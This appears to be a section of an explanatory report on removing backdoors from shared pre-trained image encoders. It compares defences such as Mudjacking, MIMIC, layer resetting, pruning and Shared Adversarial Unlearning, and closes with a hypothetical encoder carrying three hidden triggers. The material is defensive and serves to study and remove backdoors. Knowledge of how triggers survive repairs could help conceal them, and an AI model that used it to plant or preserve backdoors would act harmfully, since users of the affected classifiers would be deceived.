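The pooled figures don't give each trigger's success rate, but they limit what the two rates could be. If each trigger appeared on half the images, the two rates added up to 76.84% after the first repair. If the blue trigger then succeeded 3.5% of the time, as a single trigger in random positions did after the same type of repair, the red one still succeeded about 73% of the time.

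The first repair probably weakened the red trigger too. Before the repair, each trigger must have succeeded at least 94.62% of the time, and afterwards neither can have exceeded 76.84%. The two squares differed only in colour, so training the encoder to ignore one may have partly trained it to ignore the other. This might not happen with triggers that look less alike.

Liu and colleagues conclude that fully removing $n$ triggers takes $n$ reports, one for each trigger. An unused backdoor produces no misclassified image to report, so it can stay in the encoder indefinitely. Their experiment only partly tests a shared backbone, because it doesn't measure separate targets in separate tasks.

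Repeated repairs can lower accuracy, which fell from 76.46% to 74.88% when the researchers repaired an encoder three times in response to reports of the same trigger. Each repair can also require every team to retrain its classifier head. Because one report changes the encoder for everyone, a malicious customer could try to damage other people's classifiers with a false report. Liu and colleagues assume customers are honest and leave false reports to future work.

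### Repairs that do not need the trigger

In *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe MIMIC, a method that doesn't require a trigger or a report. It uses only a small set of clean images to train a new encoder, the student, to imitate the suspect one, the teacher. The student has the same architecture but starts with random weights, so it initially has no backdoor.

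A student can copy the teacher's backdoor when it learns mainly by matching the teacher's feature vectors. In that case, the attack still succeeded 69.04% of the time. MIMIC therefore also compares attention maps, which show where in an image each layer responds most strongly. It gives more weight to layers whose output has high mutual information with the final feature vector, meaning that one reveals a lot about the other. For clean images, mutual information is highest in the last layers.

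Han and colleagues support this weighting with a proof that mutual information with the final vector can't fall from one layer to the next. But the proof applies to any layered network, whether or not it has a backdoor, so it doesn't show that the last layers are free of one, and the case for MIMIC depends on the experiments.

The next table covers encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with BadEncoder. Fine-pruning, one of the older methods compared, removes parts of the network that respond little to clean images and then trains the rest further.

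| Downstream task | Success before repair | Success after fine-pruning | Success after MIMIC | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 99.09% | 6.63% | 1.36% | 83.37% | 81.33% |
| SVHN | 99.02% | 63.36% | 12.31% | 68.71% | 75.32% |
| STL10 | 99.73% | 17.52% | 8.86% | 75.98% | 72.22% |

Across these and three other combinations of datasets, MIMIC reduced average attack success from 97.67% to 8.14%. Part of that 8.14% is probably the baseline. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 76.30% to 76.77%, but only because of large gains on SVHN. Accuracy fell by 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points in the other four cases.

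An organisation might also want to use MIMIC as a precaution, without knowing whether its encoder has a backdoor. Han and colleagues report testing MIMIC on clean encoders, but the resulting accuracies are identical to those in the last column above on all three tasks. Separate training runs are very unlikely to agree to two decimal places, so one set of results may repeat the other by mistake. MIMIC's effect on clean encoders is therefore uncertain.

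MIMIC could remove backdoors that nobody has found, because none of its steps depends on a particular trigger. The encoder experiments used white squares as triggers, with one target at a time, so MIMIC remains untested against several trigger-target pairs at once. A student that copies the encoder faithfully might also preserve a TransTroj trigger's natural similarity to its target. The clean set was 4% of the pretraining data, or 2,000 images, but 4% of CLIP's training set would be 16 million image-text pairs. With much less data than that, a student that starts from random weights might lose a lot of accuracy.

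A simpler defence against unknown backdoors is to reset the encoder's last few layers, replacing their weights with random values and training them again. When Wang and colleagues reset the last four layers of an encoder with a TransTroj backdoor, the trigger still worked on 32.92% of images, down from 99.73%, and accuracy fell from 88.33% to 79.49%.

Pruning half the channels, the separate filters within a network's layers, left TransTroj's success rate at 89.59%. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, fine-pruning also removed half the channels but reduced BadEncoder's success rate to 6.65%. The encoders and procedures differed, but the triggers may explain much of the gap. TransTroj's trigger resembles the target class, so it can probably work through channels that the encoder also needs for clean images.

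Both of Wang and colleagues' tests used one target. With several targets, a reset could remove one backdoor but leave another that depends more on earlier layers. If each team resets or prunes its own copy and trains it on its own data, the organisation also ends up with several different encoders. It must then test each one and can no longer share the computation across classifiers.

### A formula for several targets

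*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to repair complete classifiers without knowing the trigger or the target. For each clean image, the method searches for a small change that makes the original classifier and the one being repaired give the same wrong answer. It then trains the one being repaired to give the right answer, or at least a different answer from the original. Adding a trigger that still works after the repair is a change of this type, so a thorough search should find it or something similar.

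They extend the theory to several triggers and targets. Let $T(x_i)$ be the set of trigger–target pairs that an attacker could use on image $x_i$, whose true class is $y_i$. The backdoor risk of a classifier $c$ on $N$ images is

$$R_{\text{bd}}(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{(e,k) \in T(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\big[c(x_i \oplus e) = k \neq y_i\big]$$

where $e$ is a trigger, $k$ is its target class, and the bracket counts 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. An image counts as vulnerable if any one of the triggers works on it. Suppose one trigger works on 60 of 100 images, another on 50, and both on 30. The average success rate is 55%, but the backdoor risk is 80%, because 80 images are vulnerable to at least one.

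Wei and colleagues prove that this risk never exceeds a second quantity, which is based on the mistakes found by the search. Reducing that quantity far enough therefore limits all the backdoors together. The proof requires every trigger to lie within the range of changes that the search allows. The bound also becomes less precise as the attacker adds pairs, because it counts an image as a shared mistake only if every trigger originally worked on it. If ten triggers each worked on 98% of images independently, all ten would work on only about 82% of images.

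The main experiments cover less than the formula does, using only ordinary classifiers trained on poisoned, labelled data, with one target class by default. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the repair lowered the average attack success rate from 96.91% to 2.51% and average accuracy from 91.04% to 90.41%. It failed against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, where the trigger changed pixels by more than the search allowed.

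These results don't show that the method would repair a shared encoder. The method needs labels and a finished classifier, so an organisation with four heads would have to search through all four. Even if the organisation used only the traffic-sign head, the changed weights would alter the vectors that the other three heads receive.

### One encoder, four classifiers and three backdoors

As a made-up example, an organisation uses one frozen encoder for classifiers of traffic signs, digits, vehicles and pets. A customer has reported that adding a white square to an image produces "stop sign". Nobody knows that a green square also produces "seven" and that a faint trigger across the whole image produces "truck". None of the three triggers targets a pet class.

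| Option | White square (known) | Green square (unknown) | Faint trigger (unknown) | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the traffic-sign head | Produces "stop sign" less often, but still disrupts all four classifiers | Remains | Remains | One head |
| Filter incoming images | Remains in the weights; blocked if detected | Remains; blocked if detected | Remains; blocked if detected | One filter and checks on flagged images |
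| Use Mudjacking once | Mostly gone | Probably weaker, but may still work | Probably remains | One repair, up to four heads |
| Use MIMIC | Probably gone | Probably gone, but untested with several pairs | Unknown | A new student encoder and four heads |
| Reset or prune layers | Probably weaker | Unknown | May remain | More training and four heads |
| Use a trusted replacement | Gone | Gone | Gone from the weights, but the pattern may still have some effect | A new encoder and usually four heads |

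With Mudjacking, the organisation would need three reports to deal with all three triggers. Retraining every head after each repair would take twelve rounds of head training, compared with four for a replacement, and the faint trigger might still survive. Replacement is therefore the better choice if a trusted encoder of similar quality is available. If it isn't, the organisation could filter images while it tests a repaired encoder.

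### What to measure again

After any change to the encoder, each team has to measure clean accuracy again, preferably for each class as well as overall. In the MIMIC results, accuracy rose by 6.6 points on SVHN and fell by 3.8 on STL10, so testing one classifier is not enough to know how the others are affected.

The organisation also has to fill in the trigger-by-task table again for all four classifiers, this time including accuracy on triggered images. With only the white square known, the table has eight cells, four with the trigger and four without. If it later finds the other two triggers, the table will have sixteen. The organisation should also repeat its search for unknown triggers, because a repair aimed at one trigger gives little information about the others.

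Suppose that, after a repair, the traffic-sign classifier misclassifies only 2% of signs with the white square as stop signs, about the normal rate. The pet classifier has no "stop sign" class, so its attack success rate is undefined. But its accuracy is 88% on clean images and only 52% on images with the white square, and this drop is the only evidence that the encoder still responds to the trigger.
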